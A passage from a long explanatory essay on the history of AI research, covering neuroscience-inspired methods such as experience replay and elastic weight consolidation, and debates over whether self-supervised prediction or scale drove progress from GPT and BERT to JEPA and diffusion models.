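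The hand-assigned modules won most of the comparisons, with the greatest advantage when there were many rules. A good division of labour therefore helps, as the theory predicted. But the networks that had to learn the division usually beat the single block by only a small margin. Some of their modules were never used while others did the work of two, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. Capsule networks had a similar problem with dead units. The study may understate the value of priors, because every network had an unlimited supply of fresh training data, the condition in which Goyal and Bengio expected priors to matter least. Still, it shows that training does not reliably find the right modules, even when the problem consists only of separate rules.

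Mittal and colleagues concluded that modular networks needed additional inductive biases to specialise properly. A supporter of scale would conclude instead that researchers should stop designing the structure and let a large network find its own. The experiments don't show which view is right, because they compared designs of similar, modest size. They support the claim that structure can help a small network in unfamiliar conditions, but Bengio's doubt was about very large networks. The reasoning models that later tested that doubt were transformers that wrote out their steps in words.

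## Demis Hassabis and colleagues: algorithms drawn from neuroscience

While Bengio built his proposal on one theory of consciousness, Hassabis and his colleagues at DeepMind wanted AI researchers to draw on neuroscience much more widely, for ideas about memory, learning and planning. Hassabis had worked in both fields. He started out programming AI for games and later studied memory and imagination for his PhD, as he recalled in an interview (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026).

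### The brain as the one working example

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, treated building human-level AI as a search through a vast number of possible designs, very few of which would work. The human brain is "the only existing proof that such an intelligence is even possible", so they thought its workings were worth studying closely.

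Hassabis and his colleagues expected neuroscience both to suggest new algorithms and to support existing ones. For example, temporal-difference learning corrects each prediction of reward using the next prediction, without waiting for the final result. The method grew out of research on how animals learn associations, and neuroscientists later found that the signals of certain dopamine neurons closely resemble its prediction errors. By the reasoning of Hassabis and his coauthors, a laboratory that finds such a match should keep working on the algorithm even if the results are still disappointing.

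Hassabis and his colleagues wrote that "what works is ultimately all that matters" in engineering and that biological plausibility was "a guide, not a strict requirement". They wanted to know what problems the brain solves and what procedures it uses, and cared much less about how nerve cells carry those procedures out. This set them apart from the Blue Brain Project, which tried to reproduce neural circuits in detail. They also admitted that neuroscience had rarely given AI a complete solution to copy, and had more often been a source of good questions and first leads.

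Hassabis and his coauthors were less ready to abandon backpropagation than Hinton, who told Axios two months later that he would throw it away. They pointed to experiments in which networks still learned when the error travelled back through fixed random connections, and to learning rules that approximate backpropagation using only information available at each synapse. They took this as a sign that the brain might do something equivalent.

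In *AI and Neuroscience*, a summary for DeepMind's website, Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) listed greater processing power among the causes of recent progress and called neuroscience an "often overlooked" one. They did not attack scale, but they expressed doubt that it was enough by forecasting that ideas from neuroscience would become increasingly indispensable for the abilities machines still lacked.

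The argument depends heavily on the premise that working designs are rare. If many different designs become intelligent once they have enough data and computation, researchers have less need to learn from the brain, the one known example. A single example also does not show which of its features matter. Brains sleep, release dopamine and store memories in several places, and intelligence might require all of these features or hardly any of them.

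### Experience replay

The best advertisement for the approach was DQN, DeepMind's network for playing Atari video games. It estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a when the screen shows s, with later rewards counting for less. Each move produces a record of the screen, the action, the reward r and the next screen s′. Training reduces the square of this error:

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

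The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so future points count for slightly less. Suppose the network predicts 8 points from moving left. The move earns 1 point, and the network predicts 10 more from the best move on the new screen. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so the estimate of 8 should rise.

Learning from the moves in the order they happen works badly, because successive screens are nearly identical and the network's own behaviour determines which ones it sees next. If the agent spends a long time on the left side of the screen, its weights shift to suit that side and it can lose what it had learned about the right. With experience replay, the agent stores up to a million of its latest records and trains on small random batches of them. Each batch mixes old and new situations, and the agent can learn from the same record many times.

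In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested DQN on 49 games. It beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. Replay was one of two methods that kept the training stable. The other was calculating the target from an older copy of the network that was updated only occasionally. Switching replay off "caused a severe deterioration in performance", according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

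Something similar happens in the brain. When a rat runs through a maze, "place cells" in its hippocampus fire one after another, each at its own location. While the rat rests or sleeps, the same cells fire in the same order, but faster. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland and two colleagues published in 1995, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the neocortex, which learns slowly. *Learning offline* (Roscow, Chua and colleagues, 2021), a review of replay in brains and machines, gives the theory's standard example, in which a network that has learned to classify living things is then given a penguin to learn, which has feathers but swims like a fish and can't fly. Training on the penguin alone damages what the network has learned about other birds. Mixing the penguin with examples of other birds avoids this.

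Hassabis and his coauthors wrote that experience replay in DQN was "directly inspired" by theories of this kind. But Lin (1992) had introduced and named the technique in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, three years before McClelland's paper. Lin's simulated agent had to find food while avoiding obstacles and moving enemies. Lin had an engineering reason for replaying its experiences. Existing algorithms used each experience once and then discarded it, which Lin considered wasteful because some experiences are rare and others are hard to obtain. Roscow and colleagues say that the neuroscientists who found replay in animals did so independently.

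DeepMind's explanation for using replay changed a little over time. Its first paper on the system, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), listed efficient use of data as the first advantage of replay. Two years later, Mnih and colleagues called replay "biologically inspired" and cited McClelland's theory together with Lin's work. Neuroscience News' *How Insights into Human Learning Can Foster Smarter Artificial Intelligence* quotes Dharshan Kumaran, a neuroscientist who co-wrote both the 2015 paper and the one in *Neuron*, as saying that parts of the network's design came from complementary learning systems theory. He may well be right about why DeepMind's team found replay attractive, but the algorithm already existed, so neuroscience supported the idea more than it suggested it.

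Experience replay is quite impressive support for drawing algorithms from neuroscience. Lin found that replay could work better when the agent replayed a sequence backwards, because credit for a reward then passes quickly to the moves that led to it. Rats also replay some routes in reverse. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) later improved DQN on 41 of 49 games by replaying the experiences the network could learn most from. Rats, similarly, replay more after a reward. The match is still loose, because DQN stores exact copies of its experiences in a memory of fixed size, and Roscow and colleagues consider both features unlike the brain.

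### Elastic weight consolidation

Replay requires a store of old experience, which grows with the number of tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, wanted one network of fixed size to learn many tasks in turn without going back to the old data. Ordinary networks are bad at this continual learning because training on task B changes the weights used for task A, and the network abruptly loses the ability to do task A. This is called catastrophic forgetting.

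The group, which included Hassabis and Kumaran, started from experiments on mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses strengthen, and the spines on the receiving nerve cells grow. These spines stay enlarged for months while the mouse learns other things. When experimenters erased only these spines, the mouse forgot the skill. The brain seems to protect old skills by making particular synapses harder to change.

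Elastic weight consolidation does this with a penalty. While the network learns task B, training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_{A,i})²

L_B is the error on the new task, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_{A,i} is its value at the end of task A. Each weight is in effect tied to its old value by a spring, with F_i setting the stiffness and λ setting how much the old task counts overall. F_i comes from the Fisher information, which, near the end of training on task A, measures how sharply the error on A would rise if the weight moved. The program can calculate it with little computation from the same derivatives that backpropagation provides.

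A network with two weights can show the effect. Suppose both weights equal 1 after task A, which depends heavily on the first (F₁ = 10) and very little on the second (F₂ = 0.1). Task B needs the weights to sum to 4, with an error of ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)², which starts at 2. Let λ be 1. The table compares ordinary training, a penalty that applies the average stiffness to both weights, and elastic weight consolidation.

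| Method | First weight | Second weight | Error on B | Added error on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 5.05 |
| Equal penalties | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1.02 | 2.80 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Without a penalty, the network learns B but forgets A. An equal penalty on each weight protects A fairly well, but it needlessly restricts the second weight, so the network learns only about half of B. With elastic weight consolidation, nearly all the change occurs in the second weight.

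Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. Their first test used images of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way for each task. In the second, one agent learned ten Atari games, returning to each several times. A total score of 10 meant it played every game at least as well as a person. Ordinary training never got the total above 1, because the agent kept forgetting. With the penalty it learned several games, though it did not match ten separate networks. The agent also had other help, including a replay memory for each game, a module that recognised which game was on, and about four times as many parameters as the standard network.

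The method underestimated the importance of some weights. When the researchers changed weights in ways that should have been harmless according to the Fisher information, the score still fell. In *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, Huszár (2017) found a mathematical problem that begins with the third task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used one penalty to keep the weights near their values for task A, and added another for task B. But the weights learned on B had already been held close to those from A, so the second penalty counts task A again and biases the network towards its earliest tasks. Huszár proposed a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, whose strength for each weight is the sum of the strengths from the tasks learned so far. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied in 2018 that their penalty was "empirically valid".

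Neuroscience contributed more here than it did to replay, because the experiments on mice suggested that protecting individual connections might be enough. The formula for the penalty comes from Bayesian statistics, which also provided a way to decide which connections to protect. After task A, some settings of the weights are more probable than others given the data, and the penalty approximates those probabilities with a bell curve around the learned weights. Other researchers had already used quadratic penalties to stand in for old data, though only in small models.

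The approach has not become the standard way to train large models. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that the approach greatly reduces forgetting, though networks learn new tasks slightly less well. They too tested it on scrambled and rotated digits.

### Structure that people build in and structure that machines learn

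DeepMind's researchers thought the AI systems of the time lacked something, but they did not want to code the missing knowledge by hand. They explained why in a dispute with Brenden Lake and three other cognitive scientists, who had argued that machines need humanlike abilities such as an intuitive grasp of physics and of people's minds. Lake's best-known program could learn a new handwritten character from one example, but its designers had built in the assumption that characters consist of pen strokes.

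Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, a reply with Hassabis as its last author, agreed with the list of ingredients but disagreed about where they should come from. Physics and the study of minds are mature sciences with theories a designer can draw on, but nobody has a comparable theory of Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Botvinick and colleagues therefore favoured agents that learn their own models of the world.

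Lake's group had objected that a rival neural network needed extensive training before it could learn a character from one example. Botvinick and colleagues replied that the group's hand-built program also depended on training, in the form of its designer's lifetime of experience with pens. They accepted built-in assumptions if these were very general, like those of the convolutional network. Sutton took a similar position two years later in *The Bitter Lesson*.

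Four of the same researchers co-wrote a paper that emphasized structure more. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) argued that AI's top priority should be combinatorial generalization, which is essentially what Bengio called systematic generalization. They proposed building in only the assumption that the world consists of things and relations between them.

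Their design, the graph network, represents things as nodes and relations as edges. In the example of a solar system, the new state of body i is

x_i′ = f(x_i, Σ_j g(x_i, x_j))

Here x_i describes the body's present state, and the sum covers the bodies that affect it. The network learns g, which might represent the pull of one body on another, and f, which turns the total pull into a new position. It uses the same g for every pair and the same f for every body. An ordinary network that takes the planets as a list may have to learn each order separately, and ten planets have more than 3.6 million orders. A graph network gives the same answer whatever the order. It also learns more from each scene, because four balls joined by springs provide twelve examples of one ball acting on another. Such networks had learned to predict physical systems and then worked on systems with half or double the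 number of objects.

Battaglia and colleagues admitted that nobody had a reliable way to get the graph from raw data. A network given only pixels, for example, needs some way to determine which pixels make up a ball. They described one option, which was to connect everything to everything, as the transformer does, and showed that the transformer's attention layers were a special case of their framework. Ashish Vaswani, the transformer paper's first author, was a coauthor.

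That option prevailed in language, where the network learns from the data which connections matter. Graph networks have done very well where the relations are known in advance. DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, uses one to forecast the weather, and it beat the leading conventional system on most measures. Battaglia and colleagues had explained why weaker assumptions might work better. They wrote that cheap data and computation made it rational to accept less efficient learning in return for more flexibility, but they didn't expect this to be enough for combinatorial generalization.

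### The abilities that were missing in 2017

In their *Neuron* paper, Hassabis and his colleagues wrote that work on the problem of continual learning had begun, and they named several abilities for future research. One was intuitive physics, the knowledge of objects and space that infants have. Another was efficient learning, such as recognising an unfamiliar written character after seeing it once. Machines also had trouble with transfer, which means applying what they had learned to new situations, whereas a person who can drive one car can usually drive another.

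The last was imagination and planning, which Hassabis had researched himself. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, activity in its hippocampus resembles the activity of running down each path, as if the rat were trying out both. People also plan at several levels at once, thinking about the destination, the main stops and the next step without imagining every moment in between. Hassabis and his coauthors wanted agents to learn from experience internal models good enough for this kind of planning.

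They mentioned early progress on every item. The claim to test is that further progress would depend increasingly on neuroscience.

### Learning from a few examples

The largest advance came in 2020 from OpenAI's transformer GPT-3. Tom Brown and colleagues showed that it could pick up a task from examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it, without any change to its weights. In one test, it had to recover a word that had random punctuation or spaces between its letters. It got about 8% right with only an instruction and 67% with 100 examples. Smaller models of the same design gained much less from examples.

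GPT-3 developed this ability because a large network trained to predict text often benefits from noticing a pattern earlier in the same document. OpenAI did not build in a component modelled on the hippocampus or any other part of the brain for this purpose. The *Neuron* paper counted attention among neuroscience's contributions to AI, but a transformer's attention compares every position in a text with many others at once, which is not much like a person looking at one thing and then another.

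Hassabis and his colleagues had anticipated the form of GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, but not that a standard network design could acquire it from ordinary text. They described experiments in which slow training of a network's weights produced a second, faster kind of learning in the network's activity. That description fits GPT-3 well. Botvinick and colleagues had likewise pointed to networks that learn by storing information quickly without changing their weights.

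### Learning that lasts

A model that learns from its prompt loses what it learned once the prompt is gone. If a user spends an hour teaching it an office's conventions, the next conversation still starts from the same weights. In terms of complementary learning systems, the model has a fast temporary store but no process that moves its contents into long-term knowledge.

This is a serious objection to calling the problem solved, though there are ways around it. Prompts have become much longer since 2020, and a program can save notes from one session and put the relevant ones into the next prompt. That works for facts and instructions that can be put into words, but less well for a skill that takes thousands of attempts to acquire, because the model has to process its notes again each time and gets no better at using them.

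Companies also update their models by retraining them. They can mix new data with old, which prevents forgetting just as mixing the penguin with other birds does. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had considered this impractical when there are many tasks, because of the storage it needs. For a company that already keeps trillions of words, storage is a small part of the cost. Companies at this scale can therefore afford the simplest form of replay, but only occasionally. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, a post about his interviews, contrasts learning at every moment, as people do, with learning every few months in a new training run.

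Changing the weights more often still causes forgetting. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a language model new facts and tested it on unrelated questions it had previously been able to answer. Its score on these fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, and by 71% with a popular method that trains a small set of added weights. When they instead gave the model a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots that the new facts used much more than the original training data did, the score fell by 11%. Like elastic weight consolidation, this method avoids changing whatever the old knowledge depends on, but the researchers added facts to a fairly small model, and a lifetime of learning would be a much harder test.

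Neuroscience still supplies some of the ideas. *Hippo*, published in October 2026, proposes a form of "hippocampal replay" that lets AI agents improve without further training, and it cites the same 1995 theory that DQN's designers did. Hassabis continues to name continual learning and better memory among the missing pieces. In an interview with Big Technology, he suggested that models should store only "the important things", as the brain does. His appeal to the brain still looks stronger here than for any other ability discussed in 2017.

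### How much data a child needs

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13, according to the estimate behind BabyLM, a contest to train language models on a human-sized amount of text. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, trained on about 36 trillion. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, about the combined total that 270,000 children hear by that age.

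The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Qwen3 learned about chemistry and law in more than a hundred languages, which no child does. Children also see and touch the things people talk about, and they start with whatever evolution has built in. These differences explain the gap, but the gap remains, and the number of words models are trained on has grown much faster than the number a child could hear.

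Better designs can reduce the need for data. The best entries in the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, were modified transformers trained on at most 100 million words, and on some language tests they beat a model trained on trillions. Models evidently do not need the whole web to learn grammar. However, the small models had far less general knowledge than the large ones, and much of the extra text goes towards that knowledge.

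Video games, one of LeCun's examples of slow learning, provide a cleaner comparison. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero exceeded the typical human score on a set of 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, about as long as DeepMind's human tester had practised. This gain came mainly from better algorithms, including replay and planning with a learned model, which were both on DeepMind's list of ideas with parallels in the brain.

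### Physics, planning and transfer

In 2022 Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind, including Battaglia and Botvinick, trained a model called PLATO to learn intuitive physics from simple animations. They tested it the way psychologists test infants, by showing it impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and measuring how badly its predictions failed. After the equivalent of 28 hours of viewing, PLATO's prediction errors were larger for impossible events than for possible ones. A similar model that did not divide the scene into objects largely failed the test, which supported the case for built-in structure.

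Three years later a network without built-in objects did well on a related test. Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, trained it on natural video to predict an abstract description of what was hidden. It picked out the possible event from a matched pair 98% of the time. Networks that predicted pixels, and language models that could also process video, scored much closer to the 50% expected from guessing. The training signal seems to have mattered more here than any assumption about objects.

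The result did not carry over well to harder scenes. On IntPhys 2, a test with more realistic and varied videos that Meta released in June 2025, most models did little better than guessing, while people were nearly perfect. In January 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues found a related weakness in video generators. They showed several of them the beginning of filmed experiments with solids, liquids and light, and compared their continuations with what really happened. The models showed little understanding of physics, and the ones with the most realistic pictures were not the most accurate. Video models have improved since then, so these results are best read as evidence that realism alone is a poor measure of physical understanding.

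Planning with learned models has gone better. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules to plan with. It learned a model that predicted only what was needed for planning, such as the value of a position and the likely best move. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their Dreamer program had learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, which takes a long series of steps, without human examples. It practised inside its own predictions of the game. This is roughly what the *Neuron* paper meant by imagination, and the predictions came from the kind of world model that LeCun wanted, but neither MuZero nor Dreamer copied the hippocampus. Language models that write out their steps provided another kind of planning.

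Transfer learning improved mostly because researchers trained one model on a great variety of data. In 2017 DeepMind's favoured method was the progressive network, which adds a new set of layers for each task and connects it to the old ones. By 2023 Google DeepMind was instead teaching a large model trained on web images and text to control a robot. The resulting model, RT-2, succeeded in 62% of tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and settings, compared with 32% for its predecessor. But later models of this type could still fail when somebody moved the camera.

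## Was learning without labels a new idea or a way to use scale?

Of the four proposals, LeCun's is the closest to what the field went on to do. He had said that learning by prediction would be the bulk of intelligence, and since 2018 the leading language models have all learned first by predicting text without labels. His supporters think this proves him right about the training signal. Others argue that researchers had been working on next-word prediction for decades and that the method needed only to be scaled up. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic who had worked on GPT-3, wrote in his talk slides, *Human Level AI by 2030?*, that AI is progressing "because it's very easy", with "scaling up" in place of complex algorithms.

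### What Sutskever expected in 2015

In 2015 it was not obvious that prediction needed only size, even to Ilya Sutskever, who had more faith in large networks than most people. *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* (Beyer, 2015) quotes him as saying that everybody now knew how to solve a problem by getting a lot of data and training a big network. He was much less sure about data without labels. "I can't even articulate what it is we want from unsupervised learning," he said, and he knew of no important application in which it made a profound difference. He said he would consider it a success once it let a supervised system reach an accuracy that it could not reach otherwise, but "we haven't achieved it yet".

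Three months later, *Towards Principled Unsupervised Learning* (Sutskever, Jozefowicz and colleagues, 2015) explained the difficulty. Supervised training reduces the error that people care about, but a network that learns to reconstruct its input has no information about the task it will be used for later. If it reconstructs photographs of streets, for example, it may use most of its capacity on the texture of the asphalt when the later task is to find the cars.

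They proposed training a network so that its outputs had the same overall statistics as real answers, even if nobody had matched any input with its answer. To test this, they turned the letters of Darwin's *The Origin of Species* into digits and replaced each digit with a handwritten picture of it. They then trained an adversarial network, the method LeCun favoured at the time, to distinguish runs of 20 guesses from runs of 20 true digits. This alone did not produce an accurate classifier. With four labelled pictures the error fell to 4.7%, but with two it was 72%, and training was very sensitive to the learning rate, the size of each step.

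Sutskever had been blunter in private. Roland Memisevic, a professor at Bengio's institute in Montreal, told RE-WORK that in a conversation at a conference in spring 2015, Sutskever had suggested that the usual approach, training networks to reconstruct their inputs, might be "completely misguided and wrong". Memisevic argued against this but later admitted that Sutskever might be right. He came to suspect that the mystery would disappear as networks moved on to harder tasks, such as generating language.

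There were signs that text might be different. Sutskever and colleagues thought that predicting neighbouring words or sentences was useful for language tasks. Two other Google researchers, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le, showed in 2015 that a recurrent network classified texts better if it had first learned to predict the next word. So the method was available, but even Sutskever did not expect scale alone to make it work.

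### GPT and BERT

His test had a clear result in June 2018, in a paper he co-wrote. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, introduced GPT, a 12-layer transformer. In the first stage, called pre-training, GPT learned to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. It then trained on labelled examples of particular tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

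GPT's average score on eight language tests was 74.7. The same network averaged 59.9 when it was trained only on labelled examples, without pre-training on unlabelled text. When the researchers kept the pre-training but replaced the transformer with an older recurrent network, the average fell by only 5.6 points. In this comparison, the unlabelled text mattered a good deal more than the new architecture. The recurrent network had just one layer, so a better one might have lost less.

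*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) changed what the network had to predict. GPT predicts each word from only the words before it, while BERT, from Google, hides 15% of the tokens in a passage and predicts them from the words on both sides. On a similar set of tests, the version of BERT that matched GPT in size averaged 79.6, against 75.1 for GPT. A version three times as large averaged 82.1. The gain from the new prediction task looks bigger than the gain from size, but BERT was also trained on more text, since Google added Wikipedia to the books.

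The largest gains often came where labels were scarce. On one test with only 2,500 labelled examples, GPT scored 56.0, the smaller BERT 66.4 and the larger BERT 70.1. LeCun had hoped for this kind of result from learning without labels. BERT also learns by restoring missing parts of its input, which is close to the approach that Sutskever had doubted.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

With GPT-2, OpenAI dropped the labelled examples altogether. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), again including Sutskever, also replied to his 2015 objection. They found web pages where someone quotes a French sentence and then translates it into English. To predict the English words well, a network has to translate. Translation is therefore part of predicting web text, and a network that predicted all text as well as possible would also translate as well as possible.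 The same goes for answering questions or summarising, if people do these things somewhere in the text.

That removes the worry that the training signal is unrelated to the tasks people care about. The remaining problem is whether a real network can get close enough to the best possible prediction, which depends partly on its size. In small preliminary experiments, sufficiently large networks learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with labels.

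GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a document, without using the test's 127,000 training examples. Three of the four standard systems that had used them did no better. Radford and colleagues also compared four networks trained on the same text, and accuracy rose with size on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. The smallest network, with 117 million parameters, got 46.0% right, the next two got 55.5% and 60.1%, and GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, got 63.2%.

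Those gains were shrinking. By 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had noted that a later doubling of size added only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, and concluded that much more hardware and data were "not the path forward". Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) quoted this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, then reported 76.2% for GPT-3, which was ten times larger than the previous record holder. It reached 86.4% when given a few examples showing that the answer should be a single word. Part of the test had accidentally been included in its training text, but the researchers found that this hardly affected the score. On CoQA, GPT-3 scored 81.5 without examples.

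GPT-3 is the best evidence for the view that size was what mattered. It had 175 billion parameters and used the same design and training method as GPT-2, apart from a sparser attention pattern in some layers. But this tested size with only one training signal. Nobody could have run the same test with labels, because there were far too few of them.

Learning "without labels" still relied on some human help. OpenAI found that raw web pages were often of poor quality, so for GPT-2 it used only pages that people had linked to on Reddit in posts with at least three "karma" points, a measure of other users' approval. Such a vote is a label that takes very little effort to collect, and it applies to a whole page instead of a single answer. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web text down to 570 gigabytes, partly by favouring pages that resembled known good sources.

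### Counting the bits in text

LeCun's argument about how much information a training signal contains can be extended to GPT-3. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and GPT-3's is the same size. Picking one of them takes log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits. Brown and colleagues trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives

300 × 10⁹ × 15.6 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹² bits.

GPT-3's training text comes to 4.7 trillion bits, or about 27 per parameter. ImageNet's labels contain about 13 million bits, or roughly an eighth of a bit per parameter for a 100-million-parameter network.

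The true amount is lower, because the calculation treats all tokens as equally likely. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that a token holds about 11 bits of information for a model that predicts from token frequencies alone, and about 3 for a well-trained network that uses the preceding text. GPT-3's results fit this estimate fairly well. On a standard collection of newspaper text, its uncertainty about the next word was equivalent to choosing among 20.5 equally likely words, or 4.4 bits, compared with 5.2 bits for GPT-2.

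At 3 bits per token, the total is 0.9 trillion bits, still about 70,000 times as much as the ImageNet labels. Some of that information is also useless. A writer may choose between "big" and "large" almost at random, and memorising the choice doesn't help a network with another text.

The calculation supports LeCun's claim that labels could not provide enough information to train a very large network, but it also shows a weakness in his argument. By the same raw count, about 34 hours of small, uncompressed colour video contains 4.7 trillion bits. If the number of bits were what mattered, training on video should have worked much better than training on text.

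### Why text came first

Text avoids the blurring that spoiled video prediction because each possible next token gets its own probability. The network calculates a score s for each token and converts the scores:

P(token i) = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The sum covers about 50,000 tokens, which a computer can handle easily. Training then penalises the network by −log₂ P, where P is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose the next word is "left" half the time and "right" half the time. A network that gives each word a probability of ½ has a penalty of 1 bit every time. One that gives 99% to "left" has a penalty of almost zero when the next word is "left" and 6.6 bits when it is "right", for an average of about 3.3. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the network's probabilities match the real ones.

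The probability of a long passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A network can therefore assign probabilities to an enormous number of possible passages without listing them.

Adversarial training, LeCun's remedy for video, trains two networks together and tends to fail if one gets too far ahead of the other. A language model has one network and a fixed penalty, so adding parameters and data is mostly an engineering problem. Adversarial networks learned to produce very convincing faces, but GPT and BERT didn't use them. The successes of self-supervised learning in text that LeCun listed in October 2019 all worked by predicting words from their surroundings.

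Text has another advantage over video, which is that people have already decided what is worth writing down. A sentence about a falling glass leaves out the reflections in each splinter that a video would include. A model that predicts text therefore starts with much of the abstraction already done, but LeCun wanted machines to learn that abstraction themselves.

### Images after 2019

Progress on images came partly from having the network choose from a finite set of options, as in text. In 2020 Ting Chen, Hinton and two colleagues at Google introduced SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning. A program makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The network turns each copy into a vector and tries to identify the other copy of the same picture among the rest of the batch. A batch of 4,096 pictures gives 8,191 candidates, so the correct answer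 provides at most 13 bits of information, close to the figure for a token.

The researchers then used labels only to train a simple classifier on top of the finished network. With this classifier, SimCLR got 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as a standard network trained with labels throughout, but it needed about 15 times as many parameters. At the standard size, it got 69.3%.

Masked prediction does for images roughly what BERT does for text. In 2021 Kaiming He and colleagues at Facebook hid 75% of the squares in each picture, trained a vision transformer to fill in the missing pixels, and then trained it further with labels. The table compares its ImageNet accuracy with that of networks of the same design trained on the same 1.28 million pictures with labels alone.

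| Parameters | Labels alone | Masked prediction, then labels |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 82.3% | 83.6% |
| 304 million | 82.6% | 85.9% |
| 632 million | 83.1% | 86.9% |

Making the network seven times as large added less than one point when it was trained with labels alone, but 3.3 points after masked prediction. At least for images, this is probably the most direct evidence on whether prediction was a new idea or a way to use scale, because the larger networks were of little use until the training signal changed.

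The method predicts raw pixels, and its reconstructions are blurred. The network can still learn useful features, since it has to recognise a dog to place its missing leg roughly correctly. But LeCun thought predicting pixels was wasteful, and by 2022 he favoured joint-embedding prediction.

In this approach, one encoder turns the visible part x into a vector, and another turns the hidden part y into a vector. A predictor P tries to get from the first to the second, and training reduces the distance

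‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖

The encoder E′ can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf. But training could also reduce the distance to zero by giving every picture the same vector. To prevent this, researchers usually make E′ a slowly updated copy of E instead of training it directly to reduce the distance.

Mahmoud Assran, LeCun and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with a system called I-JEPA. When it predicted vectors, a simple classifier trained on 1% of the ImageNet labels got 66.9% right. When they changed the target to pixels and trained for longer, it got 40.7%. But both results came from a design that Meta had built around vectors. Kaiming He's method, which was designed for pixels, came much closer to I-JEPA in other tests.

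### Video

For video, the dispute is still open. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, applied joint-embedding prediction, LeCun's preferred method, to more than a million hours of video. The team also enlarged the model from 300 million to about a billion parameters and its training set from 2 million to 22 million videos. Both changes helped, so the method evidently benefits from scale as much as other methods do.

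Meta then trained a model to predict the results of a robot arm's actions, using less than 62 hours of video of robot arms and a record of their movements. A robot in a new laboratory used the model to plan. At each step, it simulated many possible movements and chose the one predicted to bring it closest to a picture of the goal. The team compared this method with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates the future video frames themselves, after adapting Cosmos to the same kind of robot data.

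| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 50% | 0% |

Planning one action took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2 and four minutes with Cosmos. Because Cosmos was slow, it evaluated only a tenth as many movements in each round, which makes the comparison less even. There were also few trials, and Meta ran them. Still, V-JEPA 2 is close to what LeCun had wanted since 2016: a machine that learns a model of the world mostly by watching and then plans with it. A successor, VL-JEPA, predicts a vector representing a text about a video instead of the text's individual words. In Meta's comparison, it did better than an ordinary vision-language model with twice as many trainable parameters and the same training data. That data included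 captions, so VL-JEPA did not learn from video alone.

Generative models have advanced too, and most now use diffusion instead of adversarial training. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture or video, and the network learns to estimate the clean version. If there is a lot of noise, its best estimate is a blurred average, just as in 2015. But to generate a video, the program moves only a small way towards that average before the network makes a new estimate. Each step leaves fewer possible outcomes, so the average gets sharper. With the balanced pen, the initial noise might make a fall to the left slightly more likely, and the later steps would complete that fall.

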